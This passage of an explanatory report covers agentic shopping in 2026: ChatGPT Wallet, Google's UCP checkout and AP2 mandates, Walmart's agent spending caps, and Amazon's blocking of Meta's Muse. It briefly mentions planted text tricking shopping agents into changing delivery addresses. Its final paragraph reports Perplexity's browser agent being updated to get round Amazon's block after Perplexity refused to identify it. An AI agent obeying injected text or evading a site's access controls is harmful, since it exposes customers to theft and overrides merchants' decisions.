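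Shops could avoid much of this by taking orders through a protocol or a gateway, as Walmart does with its Agent Profiles. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* recommends this partly because agents using ordinary web pages run into CAPTCHAs, rate limits and other bot defences. But each shop then has to build a connection, which the Wallet was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The fraud and payment companies

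OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies (Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd) and three payment providers (Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe). These partnerships could matter more than the Playbook, because software updates by a few companies can change how thousands of shops treat agents. OpenAI hasn't explained what each partner does for the Wallet, and the public evidence is better for some than for others.

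The clearest product for this purpose is Riskified's AI Agent Intelligence, which shows merchants which orders came from AI shopping agents and lets them set rules for those orders. Pincovski (2026), in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*, reports that merchants using Spreedly, which connects shops to several payment providers, can now run this check before processing a payment. They can approve the order, decline it or ask for further verification. Asking for verification suits agent orders well because a shop that is unsure about an order can check it instead of declining it and losing the sale.

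Sardine builds models that estimate fraud risk. Its custom models helped the gift card exchange Raise cut its chargeback rate from 0.53% to 0.29%, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). The share of orders that staff reviewed by hand fell from as much as 18% to 0.25%. Forter and Signifyd also screen orders for merchants, but OpenAI has not described any feature that either company built for the Wallet.

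Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe process payments, so they can pass information about an agent's order between the shop and the card network. In *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, Josef (2026) of Checkout.com welcomed OpenAI's decision to leave checkout under merchants' control. Because merchants keep that control, their own fraud rules still determine whether an agent's order goes through.

### A hypothetical example: 10,000 automated checkouts

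Whether a shop should bother to sort agents from other bots depends largely on how many of them are trying to buy something. In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 automated checkout attempts in a month.

The shop makes $15 on a legitimate $60 order. On a fraudulent one it loses $60, which is $45 for the goods and postage plus a $15 chargeback fee. Card issuers decline most attempts with stolen cards, so this example assumes that one unwanted bot in ten would succeed if the shop let them all in. Each unwanted attempt would then cost the shop $6 on average.

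The shop could block every bot, admit every bot, or use a system that sorts them. Suppose the system refuses 20% of legitimate agents and admits 2% of unwanted bots. The table includes lost profit from refused customers as a cost.

| Legitimate agents | Cost of blocking all | Cost of admitting all | Cost of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | $1,500 | $59,400 | $1,488 |
| 1,000 (10%) | $15,000 | $54,000 | $4,080 |
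| 4,000 (40%) | $60,000 | $36,000 | $12,720 |

When only 1% of the bots are customers' agents, sorting them saves the shop $12 a month, which won't pay for the software. At 10%, it saves almost $11,000. Once customers' agents make more than about 29% of the attempts, admitting every bot costs less than blocking every bot, though sorting them costs far less than either.

The example assumes that a refused customer is lost. If half of them came back and bought the item themselves, blocking would cost only $750 in the first row, compared with $1,338 for sorting. A shop with few agents among its visitors can therefore have good reason to block them all. But people won't keep sending agents to shops that turn them away, so blocking keeps the share of legitimate agents low, and the shop continues to have a reason to block.

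Most shops were probably near the top of the table in 2026. In June, an Adyen executive described the industry as barely off zero in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). Orders were rising quickly, though. In September, *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reported that AI shopping orders on Shopify had grown 15-fold. That growth was from a small base, and it doesn't measure how many bots at a typical checkout were there to buy. Rijo's figure that machines make 57.4% of web requests doesn't help much either, since it includes bots that never go near a checkout.

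### How often shops turn agents away

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor its fraud partners appear to have published rates of blocked agents or false declines for Wallet purchases. The available evidence suggests that the problem is real but doesn't show how big it is.

The most direct evidence comes from tests by QAwerk, a software-testing company. Jarboe reports that QAwerk found shops' checkouts, product data and refund processes unready for agents working at machine speed. This finding covers more than fraud screening, and an agent getting stuck on a badly built form is not a false decline.

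Spreedly's figures cover all orders, most of which presumably came from people. Over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday in 2025, declines for suspected fraud averaged 31% more per day than on a typical November day, according to Pincovski. Payment attempts rose by 20%, so the share declined for suspected fraud went up by about 9%. Some of that increase may reflect more fraud, and some may reflect unusual behavior by ordinary shoppers, such as hurriedly buying expensive gifts for other addresses. An agent shopping that week would have had to get past the same fraud checks.

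Raise's results are an encouraging sign of what better models can do. However, a lower chargeback rate doesn't show how many honest customers a system refused, because a shop that declined every order would also have no chargebacks.

False declines are hard to count because the shop usually never learns that the customer was genuine. The Wallet could make this easier because OpenAI keeps a record of each purchase that a user approved and can tell through the dot whether the order went through. OpenAI could then calculate how often shops refuse approved purchases. It would still have to separate refusals for suspected fraud from orders that failed because an item was out of stock or a card had expired, and it would miss agents that a firewall blocked before the user had a purchase to approve.

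## How Google's checkout works and its arrival in Canada

Google's checkout avoids many of the problems that dots face on shops' websites, because Google sends each order to the shop through a protocol. The checkout works only with shops that have set up a connection and that Google has approved.

Google and retailers exchange product, cart and order data through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, according to The Keyword. Google announced UCP in January 2026. A month later, it began letting US shoppers buy from Etsy and Wayfair without leaving Google, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported.

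### What the shopper sees

The checkout works in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers questions in conversation. Suppose the woman who wants to send her nephew a chess set asks Gemini for a wooden one under $60. Gemini can show her a row of pictures or compare a few sets in a table, according to Google's *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app*. Eligible listings from participating shops also have a "Buy" button.

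Once the shopper decides to buy, the AI model has no further role. *Native checkout*, Google's guide for developers, describes how the agent transfers her to an ordinary Google screen, where she checks the address, chooses a delivery speed and a card, and presses "Pay with GPay". Google Pay, the company's payment service, uses the cards and addresses already saved in her Google Wallet.

Google keeps the agent out of this stage to ensure "determinism", meaning the same input always produces the same result. A model might misread "deliver by Friday" and choose slow shipping, whereas a form records the option the shopper selects.

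So a person places every order, although Google markets this as agentic commerce. The agent can find the chess set and help put it in the cart, but it can't pay for it.

The shop remains the merchant of record, according to Google's help pages for retailers, even though the customer may never have visited the shop's website.

Google also has a separate feature, confusingly named "agentic checkout", that does buy from the shop's own site. A user picks an item, chooses its size and colour, and sets a budget. If the price falls within that budget and the shop is eligible, Google offers to buy the item with Google Pay. It completes the purchase only after she confirms the purchase and delivery details. Google introduced the feature in November 2025 in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, with Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants.

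### How UCP handles an order

A shop starts by publishing a UCP profile, a file at a standard address on its website. The profile contains the functions the shop supports, the payment methods it accepts, and public keys for checking signatures. Google has a profile too. Under the official specification, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), the shop picks a version of the protocol and a set of functions that both sides support. A shop that can't connect to customers' accounts, for example, can still take guest orders.

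When the user presses "Buy", Google asks the shop to open a checkout. A simplified request for the chess set looks like this:

```
POST /checkout-sessions
{
  "line_items": [
    { "item": { "id": "wooden_chess_set" }, "quantity": 1 }
  ],
  "destination": {
    "address_locality": "Columbus",
    "address_region": "OH",
    "postal_code": "43215"
  }
}
```

The shop replies with its prices in cents:

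```
{
  "id": "checkout_123",
  "status": "incomplete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal",    "amount": 5100 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 500 },
    { "type": "tax",         "amount": 400 },
    { "type": "total",       "amount": 6000 }
  ],
  "messages": [
    { "code": "missing_buyer_info", "severity": "recoverable" }
  ]
}
```

Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* shows the full messages, which are several times longer and include product pictures, delivery options and links to the shop's terms. In this reply, the shop has priced the order but can't accept it yet because it doesn't know who the buyer is. "Recoverable" means Google can solve the problem by sending the missing details.

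At this point Google has given the shop only a city, state and ZIP code, which is enough to estimate postage and sales tax. This protects the shopper's privacy while she decides, but if she abandons a guest order, the shop has no email address to send a reminder to.

The shop recalculates the order whenever the shopper changes the address. In Google's example, moving a delivery from Sunnyvale to neighbouring Mountain View raises the postage from $5 to $6 and the estimated tax from $10.50 to $11.20. The shop can apply a discount by adding a line with a negative amount. It could also offer new members a special price, as in the suitcase example in Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*.

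These live replies address one of the complaints about Instant Checkout, that it did not always show current information. A listing in AI Mode can still be slightly out of date, but the shop sets the price the customer pays. Google expects half of new checkouts to get a reply within one second, and 95% within four.

UCP also has rules for quantities, which software can easily get wrong. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* gives the example of a supplier that sells screws and bolts by the kilogram and receives an order for 2.75 pounds. The supplier can convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, or reject the quantity and explain why. It must not treat 2.75 pounds as 2.75 kilograms, or convert the order without telling the AI service.

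When the user presses "Pay with GPay", Google sends the shop her name, email address and phone number, along with her nephew's full address. The shop works out the final total and marks the checkout as ready. Google then sends the payment details, and the shop passes them to its payment processor. While the shop is processing the order, the AI service may not submit it again, except to recover from a lost reply, which should prevent duplicate orders when the connection is slow.

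Google also sends information for the shop's fraud system, which can include the buyer's IP address and the results of checks on the billing address and card security code. The shop may learn much less when a dot visits.

Google's checkout hides the card number less well than the Wallet does. According to Google's help pages, it uses the customer's real card number, whereas a dot uses a substitute. Google Pay encrypts the number for the shop's payment processor, so the shop doesn't have to handle it or meet the card industry's full security standard. Google may be moving towards substitute numbers. Its earlier sample code allowed only card numbers saved with Google, but a newer version also allows a method that combines a substitute number with a one-time code.

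Some orders need information that the shop can't collect through UCP, such as a delivery appointment for a sofa. In that case, the shop sends a link and the customer finishes the purchase on the shop's website. The shop can do the same if its policy requires the customer to review an unusually expensive order.

After a successful payment, the shop returns an order number and a link to the order on its own site. It sends later updates to a webhook, a web address that Google has set up to receive them.

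### Signed permission and the Agent Payments Protocol

Google created a second standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for purchases that an agent pays for. AP2 records the user's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including PayPal, Mastercard and American Express, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*. In April 2026 Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its work on passwordless sign-in.

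A mandate records what the user agreed to buy, which a Web Bot Auth signature does not. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog describes two types: a Checkout Mandate for the goods and the conditions of the purchase, and a Payment Mandate for the amount, payment method and timing.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a wooden chess set for no more than $60 before 20 December. She signs this instruction, which creates an "open" mandate. When the agent finds a suitable set for $60, the mandate becomes "closed". Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that this ties the authorisation to that checkout and amount. If someone then changed the total to $75, the signature would no longer match. If the agent bought a plastic set by mistake, an investigator could compare the order with her signed instruction.

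AP2 also covers purchases where the user is present and authorises the finished order. Version 0.2, which Google released when it donated the protocol, added payments an agent makes while the user is away. Google gave the example of buying limited-run tickets as soon as they go on sale.

Google's live checkout almost certainly doesn't use AP2. UCP requires users to complete purchases by hand unless the service supports an AP2 extension, and Google has them do so for every purchase. None of the sample messages in Google's developer guide contains a mandate, and they list only checkout and delivery as functions.

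Google planned to introduce its AP2 protocol to its own products, starting with Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Google Builds a Cart That Shops While You Sleep*. In late July, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, classified AP2 as being in early pilots and knew of no verified case of a company other than Google using it in a live service.

Google's help pages describe UCP as compatible with AP2, but this only means that the two can work together. Google could be testing mandates privately with a few retailers, but an ordinary customer who buys something in AI Mode doesn't appear to sign one. The main evidence that she approved the order is therefore that someone pressed the pay button while using her Google account.

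### How UCP compares with ACP and the Wallet

ACP, the standard from OpenAI and Stripe, works much like UCP. The AI service opens a checkout, the shop replies with the items, delivery options and totals, and they exchange updates until the order is complete. A checkout that has everything it needs gets a similar status in both, "ready_for_payment" in Stripe's ACP documentation and "ready_for_complete" in UCP.

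By the 2026 holiday season, the two standards differed mainly in how companies used them. Google took orders on its own screens through UCP, while large retailers mostly used ACP to supply product data. The table therefore compares Google's checkout with Instant Checkout, the first service to use ACP, and with the Wallet.

| | Google's checkout (UCP) | Instant Checkout (ACP) | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
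| Who hosts the checkout | Google | OpenAI, inside ChatGPT | The shop, on its existing website |
| What the shop has to build | A product feed, a UCP profile, a connection for orders, Google Pay and order updates | A product feed and a connection for orders | No new checkout, though it may need to adjust its firewall and fraud system |
| Who holds the customer's data | Google has the conversation and saved details; the shop gets contact details when the customer pays | OpenAI had the conversation; the shop received the order and delivery details | OpenAI has the conversation and order; the shop gets whatever the dot enters |
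| How the customer pays | Google Pay, generally with the real card number in encrypted form | A token valid for one merchant and one total | A substitute card number from the card network |
| Fee to the AI company | None in Google's help pages for merchants | A small fee on each completed purchase | None in the launch descriptions |

UCP requires a fair amount of work from a shop, which has to prepare its listings in Merchant Center, Google's tool for retailers, and write software that can create, update and complete a checkout. To recognise existing customers, it also has to connect its login system. A large retailer can assign a team to this, but a small one will probably wait for its e-commerce provider to do it. ACP isn't much easier. *OpenAI’s ACP and Google’s UCP*, by the payment company Checkout.com, calls it a "high lift upfront" because merchants must support both product feeds and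 checkouts that agents start.

Google may still gain from the checkout even though it lists no fee. In May, Google announced in *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* that it would add the checkout to Shopping ads on YouTube. A retailer might therefore pay to advertise a chess set even if Google takes no share of the sale.

With either protocol, as with the Wallet, the AI company knows more than the shop about how the customer reached her decision. Cohen's warning about Instant Checkout also applies to Google's checkout, since a customer who never visits the shop's website won't see what else it sells. Google says retailers can suggest extras at checkout, such as packing cubes for someone buying a suitcase. That would help, but Google controls the screen where they appear.

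The Wallet works with many more shops than Google's checkout because it uses the shops' existing checkout pages, but orders placed through Google are less likely to be blocked.

### The Canadian launch

Google introduced the checkout in Canada on 4 November 2026. According to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026), Sabrina Geremia, who runs Google Canada, announced it in a blog post, and the first shops were Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants. Customers pay through Google Pay, which uses the cards and addresses in their Google Wallet. As in the US, the retailer is the legal seller.

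Shoppers Drug Mart belongs to Loblaw, which also runs supermarkets. Loblaw planned to offer health, beauty and clothing products through Google, according to P2PI's *Loblaw, Google Partner to Offer Canadians Conversational AI Shopping*, so the announced range excluded groceries. Starting with these products seems sensible because a weekly grocery order may need several substitutions, whereas someone buying shampoo only needs that one item to be in stock.

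Canadian customers could not yet apply loyalty rewards at checkout, although Google planned to work with retailers to add this over the following months. A Shoppers Drug Mart customer with points to spend may therefore be better off using the shop's own website.

The payment options announced for Canada were also narrower. In May, Google had promised to build the instalment services Affirm and Klarna into Google Pay. In January, it had told US shoppers that PayPal support would come later, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Just Added a ‘Buy’ Button to AI Search* (2026). Quintet's account of the Canadian launch mentions none of these.

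It was also harder for Canadian shops to join. In the US, Google was gradually opening a section of Merchant Center where selected retailers could set up UCP. They could sell directly on Google, send a customer's cart to their own website or link customers' accounts. According to *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026), Canadian and Australian shops would have to wait until 2027 for access.

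Universal Cart was probably the most noticeable difference for shoppers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* that Google launched it in the US on 15 October and planned to bring it to Canada, Australia and the UK next. The cart monitors price drops and stock, and a user could collect gifts in it over several weeks before buying anything. She can pay for the items with Google Pay or transfer them to the shop's website.

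Walmart found that customers disliked paying for one item at a time in Instant Checkout. Universal Cart might help with this, since a UCP checkout can include several products from the same shop. A cart with gifts from three shops should still produce three orders, though, because each shop remains the seller of its own goods.

Google told Canadian retailers that buying directly would reduce abandoned carts, which it blamed partly on people having to switch between tabs, apps and shops. This is plausible, but Quintet's account includes no sales figures from the US, where the checkout had been running for almost nine months. Walmart's customers bought less often when they could pay inside ChatGPT, though Google's system fixes some of the faults Walmart complained about, so the result could be different.

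Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* that Google had also brought AI Mode checkout to Australia and India by 1 December. UCP can handle countries' different ways of displaying tax. On a $100 order in Quebec, a shop can list $5.00 in federal tax and $9.98 in provincial tax. In Australia, where advertised prices normally include tax, a shop leaves out the tax line and labels the subtotal as tax-inclusive.

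## How Walmart gives each agent its own profile and spending limit

ChatGPT Wallet and Google's checkout both require the shopper to confirm every purchase. Walmart's plan lets a customer skip that step in Walmart's own shop if she first sets a limit on what the agent can spend. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced the plan on 21 October. The plan consists of a profile for each agent, a direct connection called the Walmart Agent Gateway, and a set of terms that agents must follow at Walmart and at Sam's Club, its membership warehouse chain.

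### The trouble with a borrowed login

Before the plan, an agent that shopped at Walmart signed in with the customer's username and password. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Walmart's complaint that the agent's purchases and the customer's then appear together "without any differentiation". If a couple finds two orders of dishwasher tablets in their account, each may assume the other placed the second one, when an agent did.

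A shared password can also give the agent access to past orders, saved addresses and payment settings, when it may only need to buy dishwasher tablets. To shut the agent out, the customer has to change the password and then enter the new one on her devices and in any other agent she wants to keep.

Walmart also complained that agents get stuck. An agent using a browser has to follow steps that Walmart designed for people, which the company calls slow and error-prone. For example, an agent choosing a delivery time in a pop-up may click the wrong part of the page and have to start again.

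Agent Profiles deal with the mixed-up orders, and the Gateway is meant to replace the web pages.

### Setting up a profile

Suppose the woman with the nephew wants Muse, Meta's agent, to do some of her Walmart shopping, and Walmart has admitted Muse to the Gateway. She starts in the Muse app. The first time Muse shops through the Gateway, Walmart automatically creates a profile for it. She links the profile to her account by signing in with Walmart, so Muse shouldn't need her password. Letting a calendar app read your email works in much the same way. You sign in with the email company, which gives the app its own limited permission.

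If she also uses Claude Duet, it gets a second profile. She could then let Muse spend up to a limit and make Duet ask before every purchase.

By default, customers have to approve each order, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The Wallet also requires approval for each order, but for Walmart, EconoTimes describes only a confirmation, not a fingerprint or face check.

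To let the agent buy by itself, she has to set a spending cap. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples, which Rijo points out are not fixed tiers. Walmart may ask for another confirmation even when an order is within the limit. It has not published its criteria for asking, though an unusual item or address would be an obvious reason.

Muse's orders are listed separately from the ones the shopper places herself. This is probably the most useful feature for someone who has set a cap, because she didn't see those orders before they went through and needs an easy way to check them afterwards.

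She can revoke an agent's access or delete its profile at any time, and neither should affect her password or her other agents. Doing so won't stop a parcel that has already shipped. Walmart says customers can use its normal returns process when an agent doesn't act as intended, which helps with a wrong item but doesn't settle who pays for every kind of mistake.

### What the agent can see and do

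An approved agent can search for products, fill a cart, place an order and track the delivery, according to *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The agent can't see the customer's card details or change her payment method. Walmart presumably charges a card saved in her account.

If one of OpenAI's dots came in through the Gateway, it would have little use for ChatGPT Wallet, because it would have no card form to fill in and would not need a payment token. A customer with a $100 cap at Walmart could then find that her dot needs a face check to spend $12 at a bookshop with the Wallet but can spend $90 at Walmart without asking her.

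A misled agent could still order the wrong goods without the card number. EconoTimes mentions no rule against an agent adding a delivery address, and a thief who used planted text to trick an agent would care about the address at least as much as the card.

Walmart also intends to keep most of the customer's shopping history from the agent. EconoTimes reports that agents may be able to find a customer's familiar items without access to her broader history. If she asks for "the usual coffee", Walmart could answer with one product instead of sending five years of orders. This is a sensible compromise, but an agent that asked for her usual nappies, cat food and allergy tablets would still learn a good deal about the household.

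Walmart charges agents the same prices as people and shows them the applicable offers and fees before they buy. "We price products, not people," the company said. Some customers may have worried that a shop would charge agents more, guessing that people who delegate their shopping won't notice an extra dollar. The promise doesn't cover which products an agent sees first.

### Three $90 orders under a $100 cap

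Walmart did not say whether a cap applies to each order, each day or each month. Suppose a customer sets a $100 cap, her agent wants to place three $90 orders, and Walmart asks for her approval whenever an order would exceed the cap. If the cap applied to each order, all three would go through without her approval. If it applied to each day or month, she would have to approve the second and third orders when all three fell within the same period.

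| The cap applies to | Three orders on one day | One order a day for three days | Most the agent could spend unasked in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | All three go through ($270) | All three go through ($270) | No limit |
| Each day | Only the first goes through ($90) | All three go through ($270) | $3,000 |
| Each month | Only the first goes through ($90) | Only the first goes through ($90) | $100 |

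A cap on each order is the weakest protection. It stops an agent from buying a television, but it doesn't stop a faulty agent from buying the same $90 blender ten times. An agent could also get around the cap without any bad intent. If its $180 order fails, it may try two smaller ones instead.

A monthly cap fixes this but might be too low to be very useful. Many families spend more than $100 a week on groceries, so the agent would need approval again within days.

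It is unclear whether Walmart's spending limit applies to each order or to a running total. Walmart compared a profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card, which suggests a running total, since card limits normally work that way. But $50 would be a very low monthly limit at a shop that sells groceries, while it makes sense for a single order. EconoTimes also describes an order as being "within the limit", which fits a cap on each order slightly better, though it could also mean that the order fits within what remains of a daily or monthly allowance.

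Later coverage doesn't explain how the limit applies. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), published on 29 October, repeats the three amounts without giving a time period, and 虎嗅网's article of 16 November mentions only a spending limit. A cap on each order seems a little more likely than the alternatives, but this is a guess. Until Walmart explains the rule, it is safer to assume that an agent with a $100 cap can spend $100 repeatedly.

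### Whether the profiles arrived in November

Walmart said in October that it would launch Agent Profiles within a month, but gave no exact date. That would mean a launch by about 21 November, before Black Friday on the 27th.

It is unclear whether Walmart met this target. On 16 November, 虎嗅网 described the profiles as still in preparation. Three days later, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, discussed shopping agents with analysts after the company's quarterly results. *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), a report on the call from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, covers Walmart's own assistant and doesn't mention the profiles. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't launched, because the report is one paragraph long. But Walmart doesn't appear to have announced a launch by early December either. It may have started quietly with a few agents, in which case most customers would not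 have known about it during the Black Friday weekend.

Even an on-time launch would have reached few people at first. Walmart creates a profile when an agent first uses the Gateway, so a customer needs an agent whose maker has access to it. In October, *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) said Walmart was still building the Gateway. It was due to start as a beta, or test version, for companies and developers. They could request access on Walmart's website, but only those Walmart invited could take part.

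Public descriptions of the beta don't include technical requirements or a minimum number of users, and Walmart doesn't appear to have named the agents it admitted. Muse is the most likely candidate. The Straits Times used it as the example of an agent that the new tools would let in, and Walmart listed Muse, ChatGPT and Gemini among the services through which it already sold goods. Selling through these services doesn't prove that any of the three had access to the Gateway. In ChatGPT, for instance, the shopper used an app that Walmart controlled, rather than having OpenAI's agent place orders by itself.

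The invitation also gives Walmart a simple way to enforce its terms, because it can close the connection to any agent in the Gateway that breaks them. Walmart says it will also block these agents from its website, but that is harder. It would first have to recognise an agent that was browsing with a customer's password, and an agent that has just lost its access has good reason not to identify itself.

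### Home Depot's rule

Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the home improvement chain would also accept agents if they identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for, PYMNTS reported. In late October, the company was still discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

Web Bot Auth can help identify the agent, but not the customer. Walmart identifies the customer by having her sign in when she links the profile, and Home Depot could do the same. A shopper without a Home Depot account would be harder to identify. If she sent Muse to buy a drill as a guest, Muse could pass on her name and address, but Home Depot would have to rely on Muse for their accuracy.

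Brown's rule also does less for the customer than Walmart's plan. Home Depot would know whose agent had ordered the drill, which would help with fraud checks and returns, but the rule wouldn't limit what the agent could spend. For that, the customer would have to rely on the agent's own approval step or her card company's controls.

### Why Walmart lets outside agents in

Walmart allows outside agents even though it has its own shopping assistant, Sparky, whereas Amazon bars them while promoting its own. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who described the poor results of Instant Checkout, sees outside agents as a "growth opportunity". In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, he argues that Walmart appears often in Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers because of its range, prices and delivery speed. If that's true, agents that compares shops are less of a threat to Walmart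 than to retailers with higher prices or slower delivery.

Outside assistants also reach customers who haven't yet thought of shopping. Danker told Digiday that the ChatGPT conversations that lead to Walmart purchases usually start on another topic. For example, someone might ask where to go camping, and the conversation then turns to tents. That person had no reason to open Walmart's app, so Sparky could not have sold them the tent.

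Price may be another reason. In an article about its plans for agents, Walmart (2025) predicted that they would respond less than people to emotive images, which should help a retailer that competes mainly on low prices. But the same article also proposed advertising tailored to agents and search optimisation, which means presenting products so that agents are more likely to find them. A customer who sends an agent to buy a blender presumably wants the best one, and may be less pleased if advertising leads the agent to pick another.

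Walmart was also trying to keep some control of what happened inside other companies' apps. Danker described outside agents working with Walmart's own. The clearest example is Walmart's app in ChatGPT, which runs on Sparky, according to 8th & Walton's *Sparky Links ChatGPT to Walmart Cart*. Walmart can still suggest batteries there to someone buying a torch, but it has less chance to do so when an agent arrives through the Gateway with a finished list.

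This may explain why Walmart kept investing in Sparky while it prepared to admit competitors. In early November it added tools that recognise products by sight and build a cart. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) describes them as an attempt to make holiday shopping less painful online and in stores. Walmart had also recently introduced Sparky in Mexico, in Canada and at Sam's Club in the United States.

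Furner told analysts that Sparky's use in the US had more than doubled in a year and that its users' baskets were 40% larger, according to 格隆汇. Sparky may not have caused the difference, since someone planning a party for 20 people has more reason to ask an assistant for help than someone buying milk. Even if it did, Muse or a dot might not have the same effect, because Walmart designs Sparky to sell Walmart's goods, while an outside agent may buy only what its user asked for.

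Outside agents might also cost Walmart money. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. A retailer of Walmart's size, with its own system for agents, has more power to negotiate those fees than a small shop that depends on an AI company for the sale. Most shops couldn't copy Walmart's approach quickly, because only 15% of merchants in another PYMNTS survey had product data ready for agents to read.

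## Why and how Amazon keeps outside agents out

Amazon was blocking other companies' agents while Walmart was preparing to let them in. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) describes this as a general policy. Amazon develops its own agents but doesn't allow outside ones to browse its shop or buy from it. In September 2026 the policy led to a public dispute with Meta and a new stage in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine.

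### How Amazon blocked Muse

When Meta launched Muse on 8 September, the agent could already make purchases that users authorised. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta refused. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says the block began on the evening of Sunday 20 September, based on what Amazon told Bloomberg. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block the same night and listed Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency.

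People who had sent Muse to Amazon now saw a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use," with a reminder that customers had agreed to those conditions. The block applied only to the agent, so customers could still buy things themselves in Amazon's app.

Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Muse's users might instead compare it to a friend who shops for them with their list and loyalty card, since few shops would demand to know in advance that the friend was coming. Each comparison fits only partly, because Muse runs errands for one customer at a time, as the friend does, but a company with its own commercial interests operates it for millions of people, as with a delivery app.

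Amazon doesn't appear to have lifted its block on outside agents by early December. In mid-November 虎嗅网 was still contrasting Amazon with Walmart, which lets them in, and neither Amazon nor Meta seems to have announced an agreement since.

### Amazon's complaints and Meta's answers

Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked about the block, according to Constantin. Its only relevant public statement is in Muse's launch announcement, which came before Amazon's complaints and addresses only some of them.

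| Amazon's complaint | Meta's public reply | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Muse does not identify itself while browsing | None | Home Depot was still discussing with Meta in late October how Muse should identify itself |
| Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its shop | None | None for either side |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details | Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage | Meta's own description confirms the storage; no independent audit appears to be public |
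| Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts | None beyond the statement about passwords and payments | None for either side |
| Muse shows people products that ignore their shopping history | None | None, though an agent that skips Amazon's personalised pages could well do this |

The complaint about identity has the best support. Home Depot and Meta would have had less to discuss if Muse had a standard way to identify itself to shops. This evidence is indirect, because Home Depot also wanted to know which customer the agent was working for.

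Amazon and Meta may agree on the facts about how Muse handles login details. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with users' credentials kept in a separate store and never received by the AI model. If that's right, a malicious web page couldn't trick the model into revealing a password, because the model doesn't have it. But Meta still holds the password, which is what Amazon objects to. A thief who broke into Meta's store might be able to sign in to a customer's Amazon account.

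Whether Muse "scrapes" account data depends partly on what the word means. An agent that reorders dishwasher tablets has to read the customer's past orders to know which brand to buy. It would be more serious if Meta kept that order history or used it for something else, but Amazon has not published evidence of that.

### Conditions, instructions, detection and lawsuits

Amazon has several ways of keeping agents out, and they differ in whom they affect and how easily an agent can avoid them.

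Amazon's Conditions of Use include a requirement that agents identify themselves. In October 2025 an outside lawyer for Amazon cited the agent terms in a letter to Perplexity (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, points out that these terms address Amazon users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", rather than the company that makes it. A customer who sends Muse to Amazon may therefore be breaking her own contract with Amazon. Amazon could presumably close her account for it, though that would be a drastic response to a routine purchase.

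Amazon also publishes a file called robots.txt, which sets out which bots may open its pages. Since 2025 the file has disallowed bots from OpenAI and Google, among others. But robots.txt works only if the bot's operator obeys it. The convention was written for crawlers that copy whole websites, and an AI company can argue that it doesn't apply to a browser acting for one customer.

Amazon doesn't need an agent's cooperation to look for signs that it runs on a cloud computer, such as an internet address in a data centre. Amazon hasn't explained how it recognised Muse, but requests from Meta's cloud should be easier to spot than those from a customer's laptop.

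Amazon has had much more trouble with agents that run on the customer's own computer, such as the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed the assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. When Perplexity refused, Amazon introduced a security measure to restrict it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the measure.

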